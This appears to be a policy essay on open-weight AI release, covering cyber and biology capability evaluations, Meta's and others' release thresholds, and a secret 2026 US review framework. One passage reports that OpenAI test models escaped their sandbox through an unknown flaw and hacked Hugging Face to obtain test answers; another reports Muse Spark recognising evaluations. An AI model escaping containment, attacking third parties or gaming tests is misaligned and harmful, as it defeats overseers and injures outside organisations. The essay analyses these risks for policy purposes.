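To estimate the lag, AISI finds a leading closed model that performs about as well as the open one and counts the months between their release dates. It uses two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short hacking tasks, from ones a data analyst might solve to ones that need ten years of security experience. Each model gets five attempts per task. The second is a set of simulated networks that a model must attack without help. The main network, called "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human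 expert 20 hours. Each model attacks it ten times.

In July 2026 AISI put open models' lag at four to seven months. Its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months. CAISI's results for some of the same models are similar. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model when it was released. CAISI put DeepSeek V4-Pro eight months behind the US frontier overall (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).

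| Open model | Tested by | Ability | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
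| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | Simulated network attack | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | CAISI, via Digital Watch | Overall ability | Leading US models | About 8 months |

AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

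Estimates of the general lag vary more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an index of 39 benchmarks on which the best open models were about a year behind in 2025. An earlier report from UK AISI cited outside data showing a gap of four to eight months. These estimates cover different dates and abilities, so neither is a reliable guide to how soon open models will match closed ones in a particular field such as biology.

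The most important update is a joint AISI and CAISI test of Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July 2026 and planned to publish as open weights later that month. CAISI (2026) reports results from ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, which the best closed models achieved on an average of 20 flaws.

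Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. TechInformed notes that later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so step 17 is less than halfway in difficulty. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most capable closed models completed it six and seven times. CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access and told it to.

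One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulation also has no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alarms. An attacker who needs several attempts would run a greater risk of discovery on a real network.

Testers had switched off the system-level safeguards on the closed American models to measure their full ability. The public versions have those safeguards, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. An attacker who cannot get past a closed model's safeguards might therefore find the weaker open model more useful. The lag measures only the gap in ability, so it does not show which model gives an attacker more practical help.

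A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability when progress is fast. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes an AISI estimate from February 2026 that the length of hacking task the best models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months behind could handle tasks a little over half as long as the leader's, and one seven months behind about a third as long. If progress speeds up, the difference in ability can grow even as the lag in months shrinks.

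AISI also warned that its estimate does not predict how soon open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that brought some of the largest jumps AISI had measured. The evidence since then is mixed. CAISI found Kimi K3 well behind the newest closed models, but Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that it could solve some long hacking scenarios of a kind that no publicly evaluated model could solve at the end of 2025. Closed models had begun solving them only a few months before Kimi K3 did.

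### Can a novice do more with a model?

The uplift trials of 2023 and early 2024 were small and covered only planning or finding information. A later trial put novices in a laboratory.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned half to use only the internet and half to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on harmless tasks that resemble steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed three of these tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results did not know each participant's group.

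Of the people with models, 5.2% completed all three tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. People with models did somewhat better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, and those who succeeded tended to do so sooner. They also got further through nearly every stage of the work. After pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but their data were compatible with anything from a modest reduction to a 2.6-fold increase.

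Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group to complete the main tasks. So few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result still counts against the idea that the models of mid-2025 made laboratory work easy for beginners. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because watching someone handle cells teaches things that text does not.

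*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on work done at a computer. In the study, 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems, some lasting up to 13 hours, and those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Novices with models also beat experts without them on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The models often scored even higher on their own, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

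This study has its own weaknesses. Only ten people did most of the written tests, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 did the programming tasks, usually one each. Everyone knew which condition they were in, and a few participants found some of the test questions online. But even the low end of the estimate is a 2.6-fold improvement, so these flaws probably do not account for the whole effect.

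The two results are compatible. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, suggests models may help much more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. An attacker needs both. Hong and colleagues did not test whether participants could obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project.

Company trials show a similar pattern. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an eight-person laboratory trial by Anthropic that found no evidence of uplift. But Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's trials on acquiring biological weapons found notable uplift, which contributed to its decision to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4.

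Both 2026 studies used mainly closed models, but their results are relevant to open ones. Hong and colleagues had the companies' safety classifiers switched off, which is similar to running open weights, where there is no outside filter. CAISI's results suggest that by June 2026 the best open model was at least as capable overall as the closed models in the two studies, though this does not show that it was equally capable in biology. Neither study gave its comparison group an older open model, so neither measured the marginal risk of a new release.

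### From ability to actual harm

Harm is harder to measure than ability, partly because investigators may not know which model an attacker used. When Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 intrusion into its systems, it did not know whether the attacker had used a closed model with its safeguards bypassed or an open model that had none. It did establish that the intruder got in through a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the software that processed uploads. The intruder then collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

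Five days later, OpenAI (2026) traced the intrusion to one of its own tests. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype on hacking problems, with their refusals reduced and the usual safeguards off. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied its code packages, used the flaw to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers.

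The intrusion therefore did not involve misuse of an open model, though the defenders used one, GLM-5.2, to help analyse it. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Fortune (2026) that attackers ignore safeguards and that open models are the fastest way to give every defender the same abilities. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved security teams access to its models. That is a workable alternative to open models for a well-known company, but a small firm under attack may not have time to apply.

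The incident also supports part of the case for restriction. The models had their safeguards off, and anyone can remove the safeguards from an open model. They broke into a real company with working defences, whereas AISI's simulated networks have no defenders. If an open model reached the same level, many more people could attempt such an attack, and no provider could shut it down. But Hugging Face's defenders detected and stopped the intrusion, and defences may have improved by the time open models reach that level.

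For now, the evidence that open language models will cause serious harm in hacking or biology rests on forecasts, though the evidence of harm from open image models is more direct. To attribute a cyberattack to the release of a particular model, investigators would have to identify the model and show that the attacker could not have done as well with an older open model or a closed one.

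## 2024 to 2026: attempts to define a line by capability

A model's danger depends on what it can do, so the obvious alternative to a compute threshold is to measure capability directly. Fortune (2026) reported Meta's claim that its closed model Muse Spark, launched in April 2026, matched the capability of its earlier Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. A capability threshold would treat two such models alike, but someone first has to decide which capabilities matter, how to measure them and what level is too high.

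### From Seoul to company frameworks

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. Each promised to publish thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The signatories included Meta, Mistral and Zhipu, the Chinese company that later became Z.ai. The commitments were voluntary, and each company set its own thresholds.

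A month later, in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung distinguished capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which specify how much risk is acceptable. In their example, a model must not raise the likelihood of criminals causing X amount of damage by more than Y percentage points. They thought risk thresholds were more principled but much harder to apply, because nobody can estimate such likelihoods reliably. They therefore advised companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, work out which capabilities would raise the risk above that level, and mainly test for those capabilities. In their view, regulators ultimately have the best claim to decide how much risk is acceptable.

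Companies carried out their Seoul promises unevenly. Meta first tried to meet them with its *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*. Özcan and colleagues complained that the framework did not commit Meta to publishing results, and that Meta then released Llama 4 without publishing an assessment of it against the framework. Mistral had published only a tool for filtering users' requests.

### What a threshold has to state

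A developer can check a model against a capability threshold only if the threshold specifies seven things. The table shows them for an invented cyber threshold, whose numbers do not come from any law or company.

| Part | Question | Illustrative cyber threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | What should the rule prevent? | An intruder taking over the whole network of a mid-sized company |
| Actor | Who might do it, and with what resources? | One person with ordinary IT experience, no training in hacking and $10,000 |
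| Baseline | What could that person do already? | Whatever the internet, standard tools and the best open model of 1 January 2026 allow |
| Uplift | How much extra help is too much? | A success rate 20 percentage points higher |
| Test | How do officials measure the uplift? | A randomised trial on simulated networks with active defenders, using a version of the model that testers have fine-tuned for hacking |
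| Margin of error | What happens if the result is uncertain? | The model fails unless the whole 95% confidence interval is below 20 points |
| Decision | Who decides, and what follows? | A public testing body gives written reasons; a model that fails stays closed |

The margin of error can determine whether a model passes. Suppose 10 of 100 people succeed with the baseline tools, and 22 of another 100 succeed with the new model. The measured uplift is 12 points, well below the limit of 20. But with groups of that size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 22 points, so the model fails because the interval extends above the limit. If officials instead had to show that the uplift was above 20 points, the model would pass easily.

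With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to about 7 to 17 points, and the developer could publish the weights. This version of the rule puts the burden of proof on the developer and gives it a reason to pay for a larger trial.

### Meta's criteria

Meta, which publishes some models and keeps others closed, promised in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) to apply the same standards to both. It set out those standards in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced an earlier framework in April 2026. The framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI, and commits Meta to publishing a report on each major release.

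Meta rates a model's risk before safeguards. A model is "moderate or lower" if it could not substantially contribute to any of the catastrophes Meta has described, and Meta may release it. A model is "high" if releasing it could substantially contribute to one, and Meta must show that safeguards reduce the risk to moderate before release. A model is "critical" if it could contribute to a catastrophe while still in development, or if it would "uniquely enable" one in a way no safeguard could fix.

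Meta is most precise about hacking. Testers begin with simple exercises that have a single target and few defences. If the model reaches a 75% success rate within ten attempts in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high and moves on to harder tests. The first test is more sensitive than it sounds. If the attempts are independent and the exercises equally hard, a model that succeeds only 13% of the time on each attempt will pass:

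1 − 0.87^10 ≈ 0.75

In the harder tests, a model could earn a high rating by taking over one realistic corporate network from start to finish within ten attempts, without setting off an alarm. It could also earn one by producing a working attack on a critical flaw in widely used software.

An outsider with similar exercises could roughly check those results. Other parts of the standard depend more on judgement. Meta does not quantify "substantially contribute" or the "significant financial loss" in its cyber scenarios. The Chief AI Officer and a Director of Alignment and Risk, who works under that officer, decide on the rating and the release.

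Meta promises to train any model whose weights it might publish further in the dangerous field, to find the upper limit of the model's ability. This is the right test for an open release, and close to what OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Meta's example of an acceptable safeguard is better suited to a closed model, because it relies on refusals. It requires the model to respond safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, a set of dangerous biology requests, and at least 40% of the time when testers use known tricks to get around its refusals.

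### Muse Spark, closed and then open

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* applied these criteria in April 2026. The model solved 65.4% of the exercises in Cybench, a hacking benchmark, on the first attempt, but none of ten longer attack scenarios. Meta rated its cyber risk moderate or lower. It rated the chemical and biological weapons risk high before safeguards, because the tests could not rule out a substantial contribution to an attack. Meta made its system refuse dangerous requests, detect persistent misuse and watch for suspicious patterns in users' activity over time. It judged that these measures reduced the risk to moderate, and released the model in its Meta AI product.

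That judgement did not cover publishing the weights. Monitoring works only while Meta runs the model, and Meta had not tested malicious fine-tuning because it assumed users would have no access to the weights. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, as saying that Muse Spark "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". Wang's conclusion follows from the framework, since an open version would have kept its high rating unless Meta could show other safeguards would survive fine-tuning. But the report supports his conclusion only indirectly, because Meta had tested a closed product.

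The report also contains some evidence for the opposite view. Meta compared Muse Spark with three open models, which it did not name, on tests of the practical obstacles to an attack:

| Obstacles tested | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out an attack | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

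Model A outperformed Muse Spark on biological threats and matched it on carrying out an attack. If Meta had asked only how much risk Muse Spark would add beyond existing open models, it might have found the biological risk acceptable. But Meta asked whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe, and by that standard a rival's earlier release does not make the risk acceptable.

Meta's position changed within months. In July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) again recorded a high rating before safeguards. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and presented open American models as an answer to Chinese ones. In September, Meta would not say whether it would publish the weights of version 1.3, according to *Meta's new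 AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

On 15 October Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the company gave the model additional safety training because its weights would be open, and found that it met the thresholds for release. Meta kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Wang gave security and performance as the reasons.

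Meta may have had good grounds for the change, since later tests could have resolved the uncertainty behind the April rating. But it published the weights with a model card and promised the full evaluation report "soon". Because the release is irreversible, the full report should come first, while a reader who finds a mistake can still prevent the release. The extra safety training is weak reassurance because users can remove it. In October Meta referred to a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", a different name from the one in April, so an outsider would need to check whether the criteria had changed between the two decisions.

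### Absolute and relative lines

An absolute line stays at a fixed level of danger, whatever other developers publish. Meta's cyber criteria come close to setting one, because they compare an attack using the model with what attackers could do "absent Frontier AI capabilities". The critical level departs from this by using the word "uniquely", since a model is no longer unique once a rival can do the same thing.

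A relative line allows a release if the model is no more dangerous than what is already open. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, mainly used this approach for its open model Inkling. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests, a fine-tuning study and trials by four outside organisations. From these, the company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models, but it called such a finding "important but not sufficient". A model with no new dangerous ability could still make an existing one easier to use, so the company also considered how accessible and customisable Inkling was.

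The relative approach avoids pointless refusals, because blocking a model that adds nothing deprives users of it without stopping any attacker. But the line can rise even when everyone obeys the rule. Suppose officials allow any model that scores no higher than the best open one on a 100-point hacking test, and the test cannot reliably detect differences of three points or less:

1. The best open model scores 40, so a new model can score up to 43 and still pass.
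2. A developer publishes a model that scores 43. Officials now compare new models with this one, and the limit rises to 46.
3. Two more developers in turn publish models at the limit. The best open model now scores 49, and the limit is 52.
4. A developer in a country without the rule publishes a model that scores 60. The limit jumps to 63.
5. Another developer submits a model that scores 62. Officials would have refused it at the start, but now it passes.

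Nobody decided that a score of 62 was safe. An absolute line at 55 would have kept the last model closed, but with little benefit, because attackers could already download the model that scored 60. An absolute line works well only while the rule covers every developer able to cross it. It also goes out of date if defenders fix the weaknesses that a model scoring 55 could exploit. Officials then have to raise the line or keep blocking models that have become fairly harmless.

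Officials could prevent the slow creep by keeping the same comparison model for a year, though that would not help with the foreign release. They could also use a relative line for single releases and an absolute line to judge when open models in general had become dangerous enough to require stronger network defences or tighter controls on laboratory materials.

### Release in tiers

Under a single capability threshold, a developer either publishes the weights to everyone or keeps them closed. Özcan and colleagues propose steps in between, with more openness for models that developers can show to be safer.

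Özcan and colleagues propose that most models remain available for anyone to download. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download it, under security rules like those of medical databases such as UK Biobank. Others could use a model in a sandbox, a controlled environment, without receiving its weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any form of openness.

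They want government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and tests with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Security agencies could contribute classified information. They point to the "safety case" as a template for the evidence. In a safety case, a developer makes precise claims about a model's safety and supports them with evidence and argument. They describe the tiers in words and leave the institutes to set the numbers. Their own institute, the Centre for Future Generations, repeated the proposal in a later submission to the EU, *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, and noted that the industry still had no common standard for open releases.

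The tier for verified researchers is the weakest part of the scheme because the weights they receive can leak, as those of Meta's first LLaMA model did. Better security would make a leak less likely, but a single leak makes the weights public. A sandbox avoids this risk but rules out research that needs the weights themselves.

Thinking Machines instead proposes releasing a model in stages. A developer might first offer monitored access through its own service, then let users fine-tune the model there, and give vetted defenders early access. It would publish the weights only when the evidence supported doing so. Defenders could use the time before publication to find and fix weaknesses, and a model that was too risky at first might become safe to publish later. The company admits that the stages would have to follow one another quickly, or what defenders learned would be out of date.

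### Problems of measurement

All of these schemes depend on tests, and even a test that includes malicious fine-tuning, like that of Wallace and colleagues, may understate what people later get a model to do. Some developers have cited filtered training data to justify an open release, but the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found that the filtering of protein models would not necessarily withstand fine-tuning. Officials could set the line below the capability they fear, to allow for later improvements, but they would have to guess how far below.

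Benchmarks also become less useful as models' scores converge. In Meta's April report, Muse Spark and two rivals scored between 88.4% and 90.1% on WMDP-Bio, the biology test that O'Brien and colleagues used in their filtering study. On the equivalent cyber test, four models scored between 89.8% and 90.5%. Regulators can learn almost nothing from such small differences about which model is more dangerous. They can switch to harder tests, but they must also run older models on them to know whether the line has moved.

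Developers can also manipulate scores. According to Fortune, Meta admitted using specialised, unreleased versions of Llama 4 to raise its benchmark results. Companies want high scores when they advertise a model, but a capability threshold would give them a reason to want low ones, because they could publish a model that scored below it. Scores can mislead even if nobody cheats. For example, Meta suspected that two rival models had memorised winning solutions to a machine-learning test.

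Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The evaluation group Apollo Research found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model it had examined before. In Meta's own checks, the model's output showed suspicion of being tested in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks but only 2.0% from internal ones. Meta found some effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which tested dangerous abilities. These results are a reason to keep tests private, and Meta keeps some of its tests from the teams that train its models. Trials with human participants are harder to game but slow, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks.

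Critics also object that developers assess their own models. Özcan and colleagues note that Anthropic flagged its closed Claude Opus 4 as a potentially high weapons risk, while DeepSeek openly published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. The comparison shows that a release can depend on which company made the model. It does not prove that R1 was as dangerous, because, as they acknowledge, those benchmarks do not measure weapons risk. Outside testers help, though the developer usually chooses them and still makes the final decision. A public body that gave every developer the same test would be fairer, if it had the staff and expertise.

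The hardest objection to an open standard is that published tests could help attackers. A detailed list of the obstacles to making a weapon, with notes on which ones a model can overcome, would be useful to someone planning an attack. Test questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which makes the test useless. Meta withholds the detailed steps in its threat scenarios for security reasons, but publishes its 75% pass mark for simple hacking exercises and describes the harder tests. If a government did the same, developers could build similar tests and estimate where their models stood. In 2026 the United States withheld more than Meta does by classifying the threshold itself.

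## June to October 2026: a secret American threshold that exempts open weights

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its closed model Mythos had unusual hacking abilities. The order directed security agencies to set a threshold using classified tests of what models can do. In August officials finished a framework for reviewing models above that threshold. They showed it to a small group of companies at a briefing but did not publish it. People who attended said it does not cover open-weight models.

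### The text of the order

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, to give the order its title, deals mostly with defending government computers. Section 3 concerns the release of new models. It gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up two things:

- **A classified benchmark.** Officials use it to measure models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American electronic-intelligence agency, makes that decision after consulting other officials. They share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
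- **A voluntary framework.** A developer can ask whether a model it is building meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners". It also works with officials to choose those partners.

The partner stage is meant to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure by letting defenders use a powerful hacking model before attackers get it. It also makes everyone else wait longer. If a developer wanted its partners to have a model on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September, and the public release would come some time after 1 October. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes this longer delay and says an earlier draft of the order allowed the government 90 days.

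The benchmark covers only hacking. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would not be a covered frontier model unless it was also good at breaking into computers.

Developers cannot refuse the designation, even if they decline to hand over the model. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes an objection from Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, that the NSA decides using a benchmark "you can't see or contest". The order attaches no penalty to the designation, so its force depends on what else officials can do to a company that declines to take part.

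The order also says that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing or releasing models. Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement through the order, because it invokes no statute that would allow one. But this provision limits only how officials may read section 3, and a separate clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, including export controls.

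### Two Anthropic models go offline

The Commerce Department used that power ten days later, on 12 June, to place export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which led Anthropic to disable both models for every customer. The Brennan Center (2026) describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5 and calls the ban on foreign users "chaotic".

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) gives the reason for the ban only as "security fears". About a week after the ban, according to Axios, Anthropic and the administration were still working out whether officials could lift the controls. Fortune's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models became available again.

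OpenAI launched its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request, and told officials who the partners were, according to the Center for American Progress. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, called this "bad news" because the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI went ahead with it the next day. Forlini adds that on 21 July Google said it had given officials its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

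This all happened before the framework was complete. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concludes that the administration had in practice created a licensing system, in "stark contradiction" to the order. The Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, had predicted this when Trump signed the order.

The Commerce Department contradicted the spirit of the order more than its wording, because it acted under export law and not under section 3. The distinction hardly matters to a company deciding whether to cooperate. OpenAI agreed two weeks after watching a competitor lose its best products, so its agreement is weak evidence that the process was voluntary. Ramkumar (2026) reports in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that industry executives thought it risky to bypass the review, especially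 if a safety problem emerged later.

The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It also notes that the Defense Department had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February and was fighting in court to label the company a "supply chain risk". That history does not show that the export controls were retaliation, but outsiders cannot rule it out without a published standard to compare the decision with.

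### What companies heard in August

On 4 August White House staff went through the new framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. SmarterX, an AI education company, puts the number at about 12. The companies agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that only participating companies would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

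What the public knows therefore comes from anonymous accounts. The fullest is Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and it differs from the order on several points:

| | The order | The framework, as people briefed on it described it |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold of cyber ability | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks |
| Who decides | The NSA's director, after consulting others | Officials from several parts of the administration review the model |
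| Access | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | A 30-day review, with high-security storage, limits on employees' access and detailed logs |
| Version of the model | Not specified | As close to the public release as possible |
| Trusted partners | Developers and officials choose them together | Unclear who they are, or whether foreign governments qualify |
| Open weights | Not mentioned | Excluded, with a clause that nothing in the framework restricts open models after release |

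The word "closed" is the most important addition. The order would have let the NSA designate any model that was good enough at hacking, regardless of how its developer distributed it.

People at the briefing told Axios that the framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. Ramkumar's sources tied "state-of-the-art" to cyber benchmarks but expected companies and the White House to interpret it differently. They thought it would probably cover the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and perhaps none from Meta or Elon Musk's SpaceX. The NSA's classified threshold may be the number that defines the term. If so, even the companies that officials had invited apparently did not learn it.

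### Are Chinese open models exempt too?

Ramkumar described an exemption for open models "made by U.S. companies". Hess relayed the same wording, as did *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Other reports mentioned no nationality. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three people familiar with the policy as saying it would not apply to open-weight models. SmarterX cites a Bloomberg report that Chinese open models also appeared to be exempt.

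The review probably leaves out all open-weight models, including Chinese ones, though nobody can confirm this without the text. The definition that Axios obtained requires a covered model to be closed, which would exclude open models from any country. Ramkumar also reported that only makers of closed American models would submit them for review.

The reports differ because American and Chinese open models may be treated differently outside the framework. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a public-affairs firm, says a voluntary cooperation scheme "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3, and that officials were separately negotiating over restrictions on their use. The clause about released open models would not prevent such restrictions, because it limits only how the framework itself can be interpreted.

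The exemption may not last. At the same meeting, officials told companies that they were considering adding open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. Xinhua's sources also expected that an open model could face review later if there were a breakthrough in its abilities.

### Reasons for the secrecy and the exemption

The White House declined to comment when Axios asked about its decision not to publish. Forlini could not determine whether the motive was national security, a wish to avoid advice from outside experts or something else.

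The best defence of this secrecy covers only part of what officials withheld. Publishing the benchmark's questions could help attackers, and could help developers cheat on it. A detailed description of the framework's rules for storing unreleased models and limiting access to them might help a thief. But these concerns give no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the names of the offices that review it. The order classifies the benchmark. It neither classifies the framework nor requires anyone to publish it.

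There are several possible reasons for the exemption. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models do not yet match the top American products. If the NSA examines the best closed models, it should see a new hacking ability months before an open model acquires it, which is the early warning that NTIA recommended in 2024. Officials would then learn little from testing the weaker open models, and the tests could delay small developers by a month. This is a sensible way to use scarce testers if someone acts on the warning before the open models catch up. No account of the framework mentions a plan for doing so.

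Another reason is industrial policy. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests the administration wants more American open models after the recent alarm over Chinese ones. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that officials seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. This fits the 2025 AI Action Plan, which treated leading open models as a strategic asset.

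Lobbying may also have played a part. Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University, writing in Tech Policy Press, attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the new Little Tech Association. The campaign originally opposed proposals to restrict Chinese open models. Nvidia publishes its own open models, and its head, Jensen Huang, met Trump and the Commerce Secretary in the week before the briefing. Axios reports the meetings but not what the three men discussed.

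The government also has less leverage over open models, since export controls achieve little once the weights are public. A review would have to finish before publication to be of much use.

### Objections to the secrecy

Twenty-eight organisations wrote to Trump on 9 September to ask him to release the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, and groups from both left and right signed it. The signatories accepted that officials might have legitimate reasons to withhold some parts, but they wanted the framework's "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details" made public, partly because Congress was working on its own rules and needed to see what the administration had done.

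The letter also argues that a framework shared only with the largest companies could entrench them and lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials generally kept smaller and open-source companies out of the talks. The exclusion was partial. Forlini's sources said some smaller companies attended on 4 August, and Meta and Nvidia publish open weights.

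A company that took part in the discussions can plan a launch around the review, because it knows how finished the model should be and what kind of storage officials expect. A start-up with a strong closed model knows neither, and may not realise that officials would want to see its model at all. The three largest laboratories benefit from having influenced the rules and from knowing them, but they also bear most of the burden of the review, because they have to delay their best products.

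Small open-weight developers seem to lose the least for now, because their models are exempt. The letter still lists them among the victims, with some justification, because they rely on an exemption they cannot read. Nobody has said publicly whether a model with a restrictive licence like Llama's counts as open. It is also unclear what happens to a model that starts as a paid service and becomes downloadable later, as Thinking Machines recommends. A developer might need a review for the closed stage but not for the riskier step of publishing the weights.

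The objection about accountability is stronger. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which officials secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee. In another, a president delays one company's model but lets through one from a rival in which he or his family has invested. The objection holds even if neither has happened, because nothing in the published order would reveal such a decision.

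Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and two White House offices on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the suit seeks to enforce an August Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme. The group has also asked for a preliminary injunction. Because the Act lets agencies withhold properly classified material, the group is more likely to obtain the framework than to obtain the NSA's benchmark.

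Allen also argues that the administration set up the process without "legal authority of any kind". That claim is too broad if companies can refuse, since an agency needs little authority to accept help that someone offers. The claim is stronger if the review is compulsory in practice, because the government would then need a law that permits it. Export law was written to control what leaves the country, not to approve what Americans may use at home.

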